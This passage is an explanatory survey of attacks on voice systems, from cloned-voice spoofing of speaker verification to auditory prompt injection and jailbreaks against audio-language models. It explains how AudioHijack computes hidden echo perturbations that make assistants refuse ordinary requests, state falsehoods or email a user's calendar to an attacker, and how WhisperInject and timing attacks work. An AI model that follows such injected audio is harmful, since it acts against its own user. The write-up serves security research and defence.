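Speaker verification measures how closely a voice matches Nora's, so a good copy of her voice also gets a high score. According to Kamel and colleagues, researchers got past early verification systems with a simple recording in the 1990s. Many banks and call centres therefore add a spoofing detector, which estimates whether the sound came from a live person. Home assistants have been slower to add one. Kassis and Hengartner noted in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023) that neither Siri nor Google Assistant used a spoofing detector.

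### What detectors look for

A replayed recording has passed through an extra microphone and a loudspeaker, and both leave traces. A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies more strongly than others, so a detector can look for an uneven spectrum. An attacker can compensate by boosting the weak frequencies before playing the recording. *When the Differences in Frequency Domain are Compensated* (2020) describes this attack and a detector called DualGuard, which also looks for ringing, a brief oscillation in the waveform. According to the paper, a replay must leave an uneven spectrum, ringing or both. DualGuard was about 98% accurate on the compensated replays and over 90% accurate on ordinary ones.

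Loudspeakers and microphones are also slightly nonlinear, which DolphinAttack exploits. If a voice contains tones at 300 and 500 Hz, the nonlinearity adds a faint tone at 800 Hz whose phase depends on the phases of the other two. Higher-order spectral analysis can measure this dependence, which a spectrogram misses because it shows only energy. *Towards Vulnerability Analysis of Voice-Driven Interfaces and Countermeasures for Replay Attacks* (Malik, Malik and Baumann, 2019) uses this analysis to detect replays on smart speakers. The paper also describes replaying recordings to a Google Home through an Amazon Echo, using Alexa's calling feature.

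A cloned voice that an attacker feeds directly into a phone call or an app has no loudspeaker traces, so the detector has to look for traces of synthesis. These include unnatural noise and completely silent pauses where a real recording would contain breath and background sound. Older detectors relied on spectral features that engineers chose by hand. Many recent ones use a model such as wav2vec 2.0, which has learned general patterns from large amounts of speech, and a second network trained to classify its output.

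Other systems check for signs of a live speaker, such as mouth movements or the shape of the vocal tract, sometimes with additional sensors. Kassis and Hengartner consider these methods less practical because they depend on the device and where the user holds it. A simpler precaution is to ask the user to repeat a random phrase. This stops an attacker who has only old recordings, but cloning software can produce the phrase within seconds.

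### Error rates and rare attacks

A detector gives each clip a score and accepts it as live speech if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. $P_{\text{rej}}(\tau)$ is the share of genuine clips that it wrongly rejects, and $P_{\text{acc}}(\tau)$ is the share of spoofed clips that it wrongly accepts. As in speaker verification, the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two shares are equal. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

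This measure does not account for how often attacks happen. Suppose Nora's bank receives 10,000 login attempts, one of which is a spoof, and its detector rejects 5% of genuine customers and accepts 5% of spoofs. It rejects about 500 genuine customers and has a 95% chance of catching the spoof, so on average it rejects about 526 genuine customers for each spoof it catches. If 500 of the attempts were spoofs, the same detector would catch 475 of them and reject 475 genuine customers.

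Whether 526 rejections are too many depends on what the bank does after each one. It may accept that many if Nora only has to enter a PIN, but it can't lock 500 accounts for every fraudster it stops. It could lower the threshold to reject fewer customers, but it would then miss more spoofs, and the equal error rate doesn't show how many more.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Since 2015, researchers have compared detectors in a series of public challenges called ASVspoof. The organisers release labelled clips for training. Teams run their detectors on separate, unlabelled clips, and the organisers compare the detectors' scores with the correct labels. The first challenge covered synthetic and converted speech, the second, in 2017, covered replay, and the 2019 edition covered all three (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *ASVspoof 2021*).

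The organisers of the 2019 test of synthetic and converted speech made the spoofed clips with 17 systems. They designated six of these as known attacks and held back the other 11 for the evaluation, according to *Physiological-Physical Feature Fusion for Automatic Voice Spoofing Detection* (2021). A detector that has only learned the quirks of six systems can do very well on those and fail on a seventh, and a real attacker can choose any system. Human listeners couldn't tell some of the spoofed clips from real speech, according to the paper on the database, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019).

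The 2019 replays were simulated, and detectors generally did worse on replays from real rooms, so the organisers recorded replays in nine real rooms for the 2021 edition. They also sent cloned speech over real phone and internet connections, and compressed other clips in formats used on social media. Teams could train only on the clean speech and simulated replays from 2019. Their detectors worked well on speech sent over phone connections, but were unreliable on replays from real rooms and on speech from a different collection of recordings.

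The genuine speech in the 2021 replay test also came from a loudspeaker, though a high-quality one, because the organisers played existing recordings instead of asking people to speak in each room. The test therefore measured whether a system could detect an extra round of recording and playback, which is a little different from telling a live person from a loudspeaker.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a much harder test. Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in a soundproofed room, while this one used more than 4,000 people who recorded themselves on many different devices. One group of contributors built voice-cloning systems, and the organisers used the cloned speech to train stand-in verifiers and detectors. A second group then tuned its own cloning systems to fool these stand-ins before cloning the voices for the test. Some attacks also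 included adversarial perturbations. The training set had eight attacks and the evaluation set had 16 different ones, with no speakers in common.

AASIST and RawNet2, two detectors that had done well in earlier editions, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best rate was 8.61% among teams that used only the supplied training data, and 2.59% among teams that could also use other data and pre-trained models. These figures can't be compared directly with those from earlier editions, because the organisers kept making the test harder as detectors improved.

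### Counting the cost of mistakes

ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by a detection cost, not by equal error rate:

$$\mathrm{cost}(\tau) = \beta\,P_{\text{rej}}(\tau) + P_{\text{acc}}(\tau),\qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{rej}}}{C_{\text{acc}}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the assumed share of attempts that are spoofs, $C_{\text{rej}}$ is the cost of rejecting a genuine clip, and $C_{\text{acc}}$ is the cost of accepting a spoof. The organisers assumed that 5% of attempts were spoofs and set $C_{\text{acc}}$ to ten times $C_{\text{rej}}$, which gives $\beta = 1.9$. A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1, so a useful detector has to score below that.

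At Nora's bank, where one attempt in 10,000 is a spoof, the same costs give a $\beta$ of about 1,000. A detector with a 5% rate for each kind of error then has a cost of about 50, so the bank would do better to accept every caller. The detector would be worthwhile only if a successful spoof cost the bank more than 526 times as much as rejecting a customer. That could be true if the fraudster empties an account and the rejected customer only has to enter a PIN.

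A low equal error rate doesn't mean a detector is ready to use. The ranking used the best possible threshold for each detector, which the organisers could find only because they knew the right answers, but a bank has to set its threshold in advance. When the organisers applied a fixed threshold of about −0.64, the detector with the best equal error rate accepted every spoof, because all its scores were between 0 and 1. The challenge hadn't required teams to use a particular scale for their scores, and rescaling them could fix this.

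An attacker has to pass both the verifier and the detector, so it makes sense to judge the two together. A detector adds little if it catches only clones that the verifier would have rejected anyway, and either component can turn away the real user. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) explains that the challenge of the same name introduced a tandem detection cost for this reason. This measure adds up the expected costs of rejecting the real user, accepting an ordinary impostor and accepting a spoof. ASVspoof 5 used a similar measure that also works for systems that combine both checks in a single score.

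By that measure, the organisers' verifier scored 0.687 without a useful detector. Adding AASIST lowered the score only to 0.681, while the best team's system reached 0.076. Like the detection cost, these scores are based on the assumption that one attempt in 20 is a spoof.

### What happens outside the training data?

In ASVspoof, even the unseen attacks come from the same organisers and often start from the same kind of recordings. The In-the-Wild collection is a harder test. It contains real and fake speech of 58 public figures, taken from social media and video sites. The real speech totals 20.8 hours and the fake speech 17.2 hours, according to *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026).

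*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors on this collection after training them on ASVspoof 2019. Their equal error rates rose by about 200% to 1,000%, and many detectors did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained the best one on all the ASVspoof 2019 data, including the clips normally reserved for evaluation. Its equal error rate was 33.1%, no better than before, probably because all the training data came from the same collection of original recordings.

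Pre-trained models helped somewhat. In *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), every detector that used hand-designed features had an equal error rate above 50% on the In-the-Wild dataset, which is worse than guessing. The best single pre-trained model had an equal error rate of 27.48%, which is still far too high for a bank.

A rate above 50% means that a detector tends to score fake speech as more genuine than real speech. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a detector can learn a misleading rule. If the fake clips in its training data are noisier than the real ones, it may learn that poor sound quality means a fake. It will then reject Nora when she calls on a bad line and accept a clean clone of her voice.

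Müller and colleagues also played cloned and genuine speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the new recordings. The share of fakes it caught from one cloning system, XTTS v2, fell from 100% to 59%. Adding noise to the original files had little effect, so playback seems to remove or disguise the traces of synthesis that the detector relies on.

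This matters for smart speakers because an attacker in Nora's kitchen has to play the clone through a loudspeaker. The detector also accepted about 98% of the replayed genuine recordings. That was correct in this test because the voices were real, but a burglar with a recording of Nora would also be accepted. A smart speaker therefore needs to check for replay as well as synthesis.

Training the detector with simulated echoes reduced the equal error rate on replayed speech to about 11%. This result may overstate the benefit, because Müller and colleagues took the echoes from the same recording set-ups they used in the test. A defender wouldn't normally know the attacker's loudspeaker or room.

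*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) discusses Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024. Leading audio detectors had an AUC about 50% lower on this collection than on earlier benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random real clip and a random fake in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that had been almost perfect would score close to that. The collection contains no fakes from several text-to-speech systems released in 2024 and 2025.

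Combining the verifier and the detector doesn't remove the problem. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), an entry in the WildSpoof Challenge, reports notably worse results on the final test set than on an earlier one, possibly because of unfamiliar conditions. Most detectors also expect a complete recording, but an assistant in a live conversation has to decide before the speaker finishes.

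### Attacking the detector and the verifier together

Kassis and Hengartner attacked the kind of system a bank might use. It asks the caller to repeat a random phrase, then checks the voice, whether the speech is live, and whether the words are correct. The attacker can't see how the system works internally and gets only a few attempts. They cloned the victim's voice, then used signal processing to remove differences from human speech that many detectors rely on. The changes had to be small enough to preserve the victim's voice and the words.

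In a study of 14 detectors, ordinary voice clones got past them only about 2% to 4% of the time. Altered clones got past the strongest detector, which used wav2vec, 11.6% of the time and the weakest 65.8% of the time. Over a phone connection, altered clones got past the strongest detector 6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for ordinary clones.

The paper's best-known figure is a success rate of up to 99% in six attempts against the whole system. Kassis and Hengartner didn't observe this directly. They calculated it from the success rate $p$ of a single attempt:

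$$P(\text{at least one success in six}) = 1-(1-p)^6$$

For the weakest combination of detector and verifier, $p$ was about 57%, which gives 99%. Other combinations did much better, and the lowest figure was about 10%. The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* also states that the 99% applies to some of the less sophisticated systems.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which may overstate the attacker's chances. Wenger and colleagues' tests on Azure suggested that some voices are much harder to clone than others, and if Nora's is one of them, all six attempts may fail.

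Kassis and Hengartner reported their results to Amazon, whose call-centre service Voice ID had accepted 65% of the altered clones. Amazon then added a spoofing detector, which the researchers did not test. They also suggested training detectors on noisy audio and reducing app audio to phone quality, because both seemed to make the attack harder.

Pindrop, which sells spoofing detectors to call centres, replied that it had reproduced the attack and that its detector caught 98.3% of the altered clones, or 99.2% when combined with voice authentication. These are the company's own results, and it didn't report how many genuine callers the system rejected, which matters because a detector that rejected everyone would also catch every clone. Even at 99.2%, Kassis and Hengartner's formula gives an attacker with six attempts about a 5% chance of getting in. Pindrop recommends also checking the caller's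 device and behaviour, and Hengartner urged companies that rely on voice alone to add another form of authentication.

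## How does altered audio take over assistants built on large language models?

An attacker using a clone of Nora's voice has to get past any check on who is speaking, but one who alters a recording that she gives to her own assistant does not. Nora has unlocked the phone herself and asked the assistant to process the recording.

If the assistant runs on an audio-language model, the attacker can compute a change to the recording that controls the model's answer directly, without needing a false transcript. The answer may be a sentence for Nora or a tool call.

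### The user as attacker and the user as victim

Auditory prompt injection makes the user the victim, unlike most jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and controls everything the model receives. The attacker controls only a recording, such as the plumber's voice message. Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, give three examples of how such a recording could reach a model: a user might upload it, a participant in an online meeting might send it through their microphone, or an assistant might fetch it from a web page or a chat without being asked. In the last case, Nora might not know that the assistant had processed it.

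Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent injection, because the attacker can inject an instruction to do something as ordinary as send an email. A jailbroken model violates its safety policy when it explains how to make a weapon, but a model that follows an injected instruction can harm the user without violating that policy.

### The first injections through sound

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper showing that a sound could carry hidden instructions for a language model. The researchers attacked PandaGPT, an open model that accepts text, images and sound. They pointed out that even a chatbot with no internet access is vulnerable, because an attacker can email someone an interesting clip and wait for them to ask the chatbot about it.

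Two simpler methods did not work. The first was to add a spoken command to the clip, but PandaGPT did not follow it. The second was to alter the clip until the model represented it internally the same way as a written instruction. But PandaGPT represents sound and text so differently that no sound comes close to matching a given sentence. It also compresses a whole clip into a single vector, the same size as the one it uses for a single fragment of text.

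The attack that worked started with a chosen output and used the gradient to find a sound that made the model produce it, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with transcripts. In one example, a user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and got a phishing message. In another, the model's first answer included a promise to follow the attacker's instruction to mention Italy. A chatbot receives the conversation so far with each new question, so this promise influenced its later answers too. The model could still answer questions about the original sound.

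These were demonstrations without reported success rates. The researchers knew PandaGPT's weights, put no limit on the size of the change and optimised the audio for a known question. Nora would also have seen the attacker's instruction in the first answer, a weakness that *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) also points out.

### How AudioHijack computes the altered audio

AudioHijack also starts with a target response, which the attacker chooses. Suppose the response consists of the tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, where a token is a word or part of a word. With $\hat x$ for the altered recording and $u$ for the user's request, the loss is

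$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid \hat x,\,u,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the whole target, one token after another. The target can be short because each new token depends on the ones before it. If an answer begins by agreeing to email Nora's calendar to a stranger, the most likely continuation is a tool call that sends it.

To reduce the loss, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the audio. In models that use discrete tokens, this gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same. The attacker therefore can't use it to work out which way to change the audio.

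Chen and colleagues got around this with a method called Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which gives every codebook entry $c_k$ a weight that depends on its distance from the sound vector $z_t$:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((-\lVert z_t-c_k\rVert+g_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((-\lVert z_t-c_j\rVert+g_j)/T\big)}$$

Here $g_k$ is random noise, and $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose there are only two entries, at distances of 1.0 and 1.2. With $T=1$ and no noise, their weights are 55% and 45%. If a small change to the audio makes both distances 1.1, the weights become 50% each. The weights change as the second entry gets closer, even if the chosen token stays the same. AudioHijack still uses a single token when it runs the model, as the real system would, and uses the smooth weights only to calculate the gradient.

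The attacker also doesn't know what Nora will ask. AudioHijack therefore minimises the average loss over many sample requests, some in text and some in speech, as Yakura and Sakuma averaged over many rooms.

Another part of the method concerns attention. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, more of this weight had gone to the user's words and less to the altered audio. They added a second loss,

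$$L_{\text{att}} = \max\{\kappa - W,\,0\}$$

where $W$ is the average attention that the target response gives to the audio, and $\kappa$ is the minimum the attacker wants. Once attention reaches this minimum, the loss is zero.

They compared versions of the attack on Mistral AI's Voxtral Mini model. Audio computed for a single pair of requests, one text and one speech, produced the intended misbehaviour for only 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the version and the misbehaviour. Audio computed for many requests always succeeded more than 77% of the time. The attention loss added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate with a single pair but only 1 to 14 with many requests, so the variety of requests made more difference than the attention loss. Twenty requests were enough to keep the success rate above 64% for every misbehaviour.

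The last problem is hiding the change. AudioHijack doesn't add noise to the recording. It divides the recording into short frames and convolves each frame $x_k$ with its own short pattern of echoes $\delta_k$:

$$\hat x_k = x_k * \delta_k,\qquad L_{\text{pen}} = \lVert \hat x - x*\delta_0\rVert_2$$

The patterns all start as $\delta_0$, the echoes of a real room, and the penalty $L_{\text{pen}}$ keeps the result close to how the recording would sound in that room. The attack uses the echoes themselves as the perturbation, whereas Yakura and Sakuma treated echoes as a distortion that their perturbation had to survive. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

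Nora might think the plumber recorded his message in a bathroom. It is unclear whether she would suspect anything else, because Chen and colleagues did not test the audio on listeners. They report signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB, but these compare the altered audio with a copy that already has the room's echoes, so they don't count the echoes as a change from the original recording.

### Results on 13 open models

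Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of misbehaviour in hijacked models: claiming that they couldn't hear the audio, refusing ordinary requests, stating something false, giving the user a phishing link, taking on a different persona and misusing a tool. They tested the first five on 13 open models, using ten target responses and 100 new requests for each. On average across the models, the attack produced the intended misbehaviour in 84% to 94% of trials, depending on the kind.

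That makes 13,000 trials, but they used only 130 altered recordings, each tested with 100 requests. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that the attack works whatever the user asks than that it works with any recording.

SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook, which has only 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio also use discrete tokens, but they have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked well on both. The explanation is plausible, since a small codebook gives an attacker fewer sequences to choose from. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody tested different codebook sizes in an otherwise identical model. A smaller codebook would also discard more of what Nora said.

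Getting the model to produce the target response didn't always cause the intended harm. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the attacker's false claim and then corrected it in the same conversation.

The altered recordings were 15 seconds long. Chen and colleagues also tested recordings of one to ten minutes, altering 15 seconds of each to try to make the small model Gemma-3n claim that it couldn't hear the audio. The success rate fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones, but rose to 89% when they altered 30 seconds. They did not test longer recordings, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in an hour-long podcast.

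### When the answer is an action

PandaGPT could only produce text, so the phishing message would do no harm unless Nora acted on it. A tool call is also text, but the surrounding software carries it out. An attacker who controls the first words of the answer may therefore be able to act through Nora's accounts without her doing anything more.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, giving each model tools for searching the web, downloading a file, reading a calendar and sending an email. In some attacks the target response was a complete tool call, and in others it was a sentence agreeing to the action, which left the model to write most of the call. Attacks aimed at a single web search or download succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of target.

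The most worrying attack used two tools, one to read the user's calendar and another to email the entries to the attacker. Either tool alone would do less damage, because calendar entries that stay on the phone reveal nothing to the attacker, and a model that can't read the user's data has little to send. The attacker can't write the email request in advance because its contents depend on what is in the calendar, so the model has to fill them in. Ultravox did this in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83% and Voxtral Mini in 59%.

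Voxtral Mini's rate was lower because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Nora would presumably say no if she had asked only for a summary of the plumber's message. But a confirmation that depends on the model's judgement is a weak safeguard, because the attacker is influencing the model. More than half of the attacks on Voxtral Mini still succeeded. Software outside the model could require confirmation every time.

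The paper's abstract gives average success rates of 79% to 96%. Both figures come from the tool tests on these three models, with 79% for the calendar and email attack and 96% for a web search.

### Attacks on Microsoft and Mistral agents

Microsoft and Mistral have published the weights of some models and sell access to the same models or closely related ones. Chen and colleagues used local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini to create altered audio, then sent it to three commercial voice agents through the companies' APIs. The table shows how often each agent misbehaved as the researchers intended.

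| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes its persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers used 50 attacks that had already worked on the local model. A real attacker could select audio in the same way, but these figures don't show how often a newly computed recording would work. The researchers also gave the agents the same tools as the local models, so they knew which tools the agents had, though not how the services would present them to the model. An attacker targeting someone else's assistant might not know which tools it has.

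The first two agents correspond directly to the local models, and their average success rates are about 74% and 72%. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a larger language model. Its average is 45%, which is substantial given that the attack didn't use that language model's weights, though the shared encoder probably helped. Phishing links rarely came out correctly on Voxtral Small, presumably because one wrong character makes a link useless.

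Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still don't transfer well enough between model families. They report no attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini Live or Alexa+, so Nora can't judge from these results how vulnerable those assistants are.

### "Inaudible" sounds and smart speakers

When Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at a security conference in May 2026, several news reports made it sound more like DolphinAttack. Futurism described inaudible sounds in a background video that could hijack a smart speaker or a phone's assistant. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* referred to malicious frequencies that humans can't hear. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also mentions inaudible signals and smart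 speakers.

AudioHijack changes the echoes in an ordinary recording, and the attacker hopes that listeners will take them for the sound of a room. Filtering out ultrasound would not stop it, because the attack doesn't depend on frequencies that people can't hear.

Inc. Russia wrote that playing ordinary media near a device would be enough. Chen and colleagues describe no such test in their main experiments or appendices. They gave every recording to a model as a file, and they list real devices, such as phones and smart speakers, as future work. A room would add its own echoes to the ones that AudioHijack had computed, and earlier attacks on speech recognisers show how easily that can ruin a perturbation. An attack over the air may still be possible. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sadasivan and colleagues designed background noise in 2025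 that injects voice commands into audio-language models, and that they focused on making it work over the air.

Attacks developed on open models move easily only to closely related models, but Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) reported that they move easily to commercial systems. Several reports also quoted Chen as saying that half an hour was enough to prepare the audio. The paper gives 32 minutes for a one-minute recording and the smallest of the 13 models, and up to 107 minutes for longer recordings.

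The researchers had reported the vulnerabilities to both companies. Mistral didn't answer a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study had tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions", whereas in practice models are often part of an application. It added that it gives developers tools and guidance for adding further protection.

Microsoft describes the study accurately. An application could block many of these attacks, for example by asking Nora before it sends an email. But Microsoft's reply, as Futurism quotes it, mentions no change to the model itself. It leaves protection to developers, who would each have to know about the attack and add a safeguard.

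### Hiding a jailbreak in a harmless question

Dingeto and colleagues also describe their own attack, WhisperInject, which combines features of a jailbreak and an injection. The model receives a recording of someone asking about the weather and responds with harmful content. The researchers suggest that an attacker could spread such audio in a popular video.

WhisperInject has two stages. In the first, it alters audio until the model answers a harmful request. This stage has no fixed target, since many different answers would be harmful. At each step the model produces several answers, a second language model scores how harmful they are, and the attack adjusts the audio to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The second stage takes the best answer as its target and computes a perturbation that makes the model repeat it in response to the question about the weather. The idea is that a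 model will more readily repeat an answer in its own style than one written by someone else.

The attacker already has the harmful answer after the first stage, so the second stage is useful only for making someone else's assistant produce it. Nora would be puzzled or upset if her assistant answered a question about the weather with instructions for a crime, but she probably wouldn't follow them. A similar attack that targeted a tool call could do more damage, though these experiments measured only harmful text.

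The researchers tested five open models, using knowledge of their weights and sending the audio as files. They report average success rates of 60% to 78% in getting the models to produce harmful content. The results depend heavily on the set of requests and on the automated judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. The average over the five models was between 71% and 81% on 23 requests from AdvBench, and between 46% and 75% on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

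A further test on the AdvBench requests allowed larger changes to the audio, which should have made the attack easier. According to one judge, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 87% to 65%, then rose to 83% when even larger changes were allowed. With 23 requests, each one counts for more than four percentage points, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

The changes to the audio were probably noticeable. Even at the smallest setting, the perturbation could reach about a fifth of the file's maximum possible amplitude. All six listeners confirmed that the recordings sounded like the question about the weather, but the researchers didn't ask them whether anything sounded wrong.

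### Does tone of voice help a jailbreak?

Users can't calculate a commercial model's gradients, but they can try to jailbreak it by choosing how to phrase a request and how to say it. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with a known text jailbreak that puts a harmful request inside layers of fiction. They used text-to-speech software to read it aloud in five styles, including authoritative, warm and playful.

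On GPT-4o Realtime, the text version got harmful answers to 44% of the AdvBench requests. A neutral voice raised this to about 48%, and the most effective style raised it to 58%. The styles made little difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the text version already succeeded 86% of the time and the most effective style reached 89%. On the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, the success rate fell from 99% for text to 85% for speech. Most of the failed spoken attempts produced answers that stopped too early or repeated the same sentences, and the model didn't refuse more often.

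The 98.26% success rate highlighted in the paper's abstract, on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different attack, in which software revised the request over 30 rounds and kept the most successful speaking style each time. The same attack without the styles reached 89.61%. Choosing the best of several styles gives the attacker more chances, so it would probably raise the rate a little even if tone had no effect.

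Tone had almost no effect on its own. When the researchers read out harmful requests without the fictional story, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference of about two and four answers respectively out of 300 requests. The attack therefore succeeded mostly because of the story, and the voice made the story somewhat more effective on one of the commercial models.

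OpenAI and Google have since moved their voice modes to newer models, so these rates don't measure how easily someone could jailbreak the assistant Nora uses today.

### A false remark in the recording

Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, tested a more recent commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, with a much simpler manipulation. They took a recording and added a synthetic voice that mentioned a sound that wasn't there, such as a distant dog barking. They then asked the model about the sound as if it were real. An attack succeeded if the model went along with the false claim.

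Gemini 3 Pro reported a missing sound in 79.65% of cases when a voice had been added to the recording and the sound would have suited the scene. Much of this was due to the question, since the rate was already 71.07% when the researchers asked the same kind of question without adding the voice. The voice seemed to matter more when they asked the model to describe everything in the recording. It then mentioned the missing sound in 38.82% of cases, compared with 22.02% when they asked directly whether the sound was present in an unaltered recording. But the questions differed, so the voice may not explain the whole gap.

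This is a failure of reliability, and much less serious than a hijacked tool call or a jailbreak. The model didn't follow an instruction from the recording or produce forbidden content, and anyone who listened would hear the added voice. Still, causing the failure required no access to the model's weights or gradients, and no hidden perturbation. If Nora asked an assistant to check a recording from her hallway for signs of a break-in, a burglar might influence the report just by speaking near the microphone.

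## How can an attacker exploit timing in a live conversation?

The plumber's voice message was a recording, so an attacker could alter it in advance, and it didn't matter when Nora played it. In a live conversation, the effect of a sound depends on whether it reaches the microphone while Nora is talking, while the assistant is waiting, or while the assistant is answering.

### The same words at different moments

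Suppose Nora says "unlock the back door at four" and someone on television says "right now". The illustrative timeline below counts seconds from the end of Nora's last word. It doesn't describe a particular product.

| Time | What is happening | What "right now" could do |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.6 s | Nora pauses before "at four" | The assistant may receive "unlock the back door right now" followed by "at four" |
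| 0 to 0.5 s | The assistant waits for half a second of silence | The wait starts again, and the words become part of her request |
| 0.5 to 1.2 s | The assistant prepares its answer | It may start again with a changed request, if it is still listening |
| 1.2 to 3.2 s | The assistant confirms the time aloud | It may stop talking and treat the words as a correction |
| After 3.2 s | The assistant has finished | The words may count as a new request, or do nothing without the wake word |

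The half-second wait and the 0.7 seconds of processing come from a cascaded assistant simulated in *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of real-time voice systems. *InteractionBench* also tested GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live, whose replies typically reached the user 1.1 to 1.5 seconds after the end of a question. An attacker has more time with some systems, such as the research system in *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which takes 2.7 seconds on average to produce its first audio. A full-duplex model has no fixed boundaries between these stages.

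Even ordinary sounds can disrupt a conversation. While each system was answering a question, He and colleagues played short murmurs, usually "ok" and "mhm", which a person would take as encouragement to go on. The murmurs derailed half of GPT-Realtime's answers, 17% of Gemini Live's and 3% of GPT-Live's. They never derailed the cascaded assistant, because it didn't listen while it was speaking. But the cascaded assistant treated every 1.5-second pause in the middle of a sentence as the end of the user's turn, while GPT-Realtime spoke during only 13% of such pauses.

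These tests measured conversational skill, with about 30 recordings for each situation, and the murmurs were part of the user's audio. A murmur from Nora's television might have less effect if the device can tell that it comes from a different source. Still, the results suggest that someone who only wants to disrupt a conversation may not need to compute anything.

### Hitting a moving target

Making the assistant do something specific while Nora is speaking is much harder. Carlini and Wagner computed each perturbation for one recording and added it to that recording sample by sample. An attacker in Nora's kitchen doesn't know what she will say or when she will start. The attacker therefore faces a synchronisation problem, because playing the perturbation 10 milliseconds late shifts it by 160 samples.

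A universal perturbation solves half of it, because it works on many different sentences. But the universal perturbations of the time still had to line up with the start of the speech. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse* (2020), computed a sound of about half a second that an attacker could play at any point while someone was talking. In simplified form, they looked for

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\,p(t \mid x[n]+\delta[n-\tau])\,\big]$$

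Here $x$ is a recording from a set of examples, $\delta$ is the short perturbation, $\tau$ is the number of samples by which it starts late, and $p$ is the probability the system assigns to the attacker's target $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average, this time over recordings and delays. In a two-second recording of 32,000 samples, a half-second perturbation of 8,000 samples can start at any of 24,001 positions. Like Yakura and Sakuma's average over rooms, this average favours changes that help in most of the cases it covers.

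They also simulated the distortions of loudspeakers and rooms, and made the perturbation resemble a sound people might expect, such as birdsong, a car horn or a phone notification. On average, the attack made a system output the attacker's chosen label 89.6% of the time indoors and 76.0% of the time in vehicles, where engine and road noise was loud.

Both of the attacked systems choose one label from a fixed list. One identifies which of several known people is speaking, and the other recognises single command words, such as "yes" and "no". A single label is a much easier target than a whole sentence, most of which would reach the recogniser unchanged. These results therefore don't show that the same method could make a modern assistant receive a command of the attacker's choice.

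An attacker can also send the perturbation as ultrasound while the user speaks, as in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, but this requires a suitable transmitter. An audible sound may not attract much attention if it is short. In *PhantomSound* (2023), 20 volunteers pretended to talk to a voice assistant while they listened to short attack sounds. Most of them could hear the sounds from close by, but fewer than half found them abnormal. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment about sounds, so a user making a real request might notice even less.

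### Waiting until the user has finished

The attacker can avoid most of the synchronisation problem by waiting until the user finishes speaking. AudioJailbreak, which Chen and colleagues designed for their "weak adversary", plays its sound straight after the user's request. They chose this moment partly because a user who hears another sound while talking may stop and start again.

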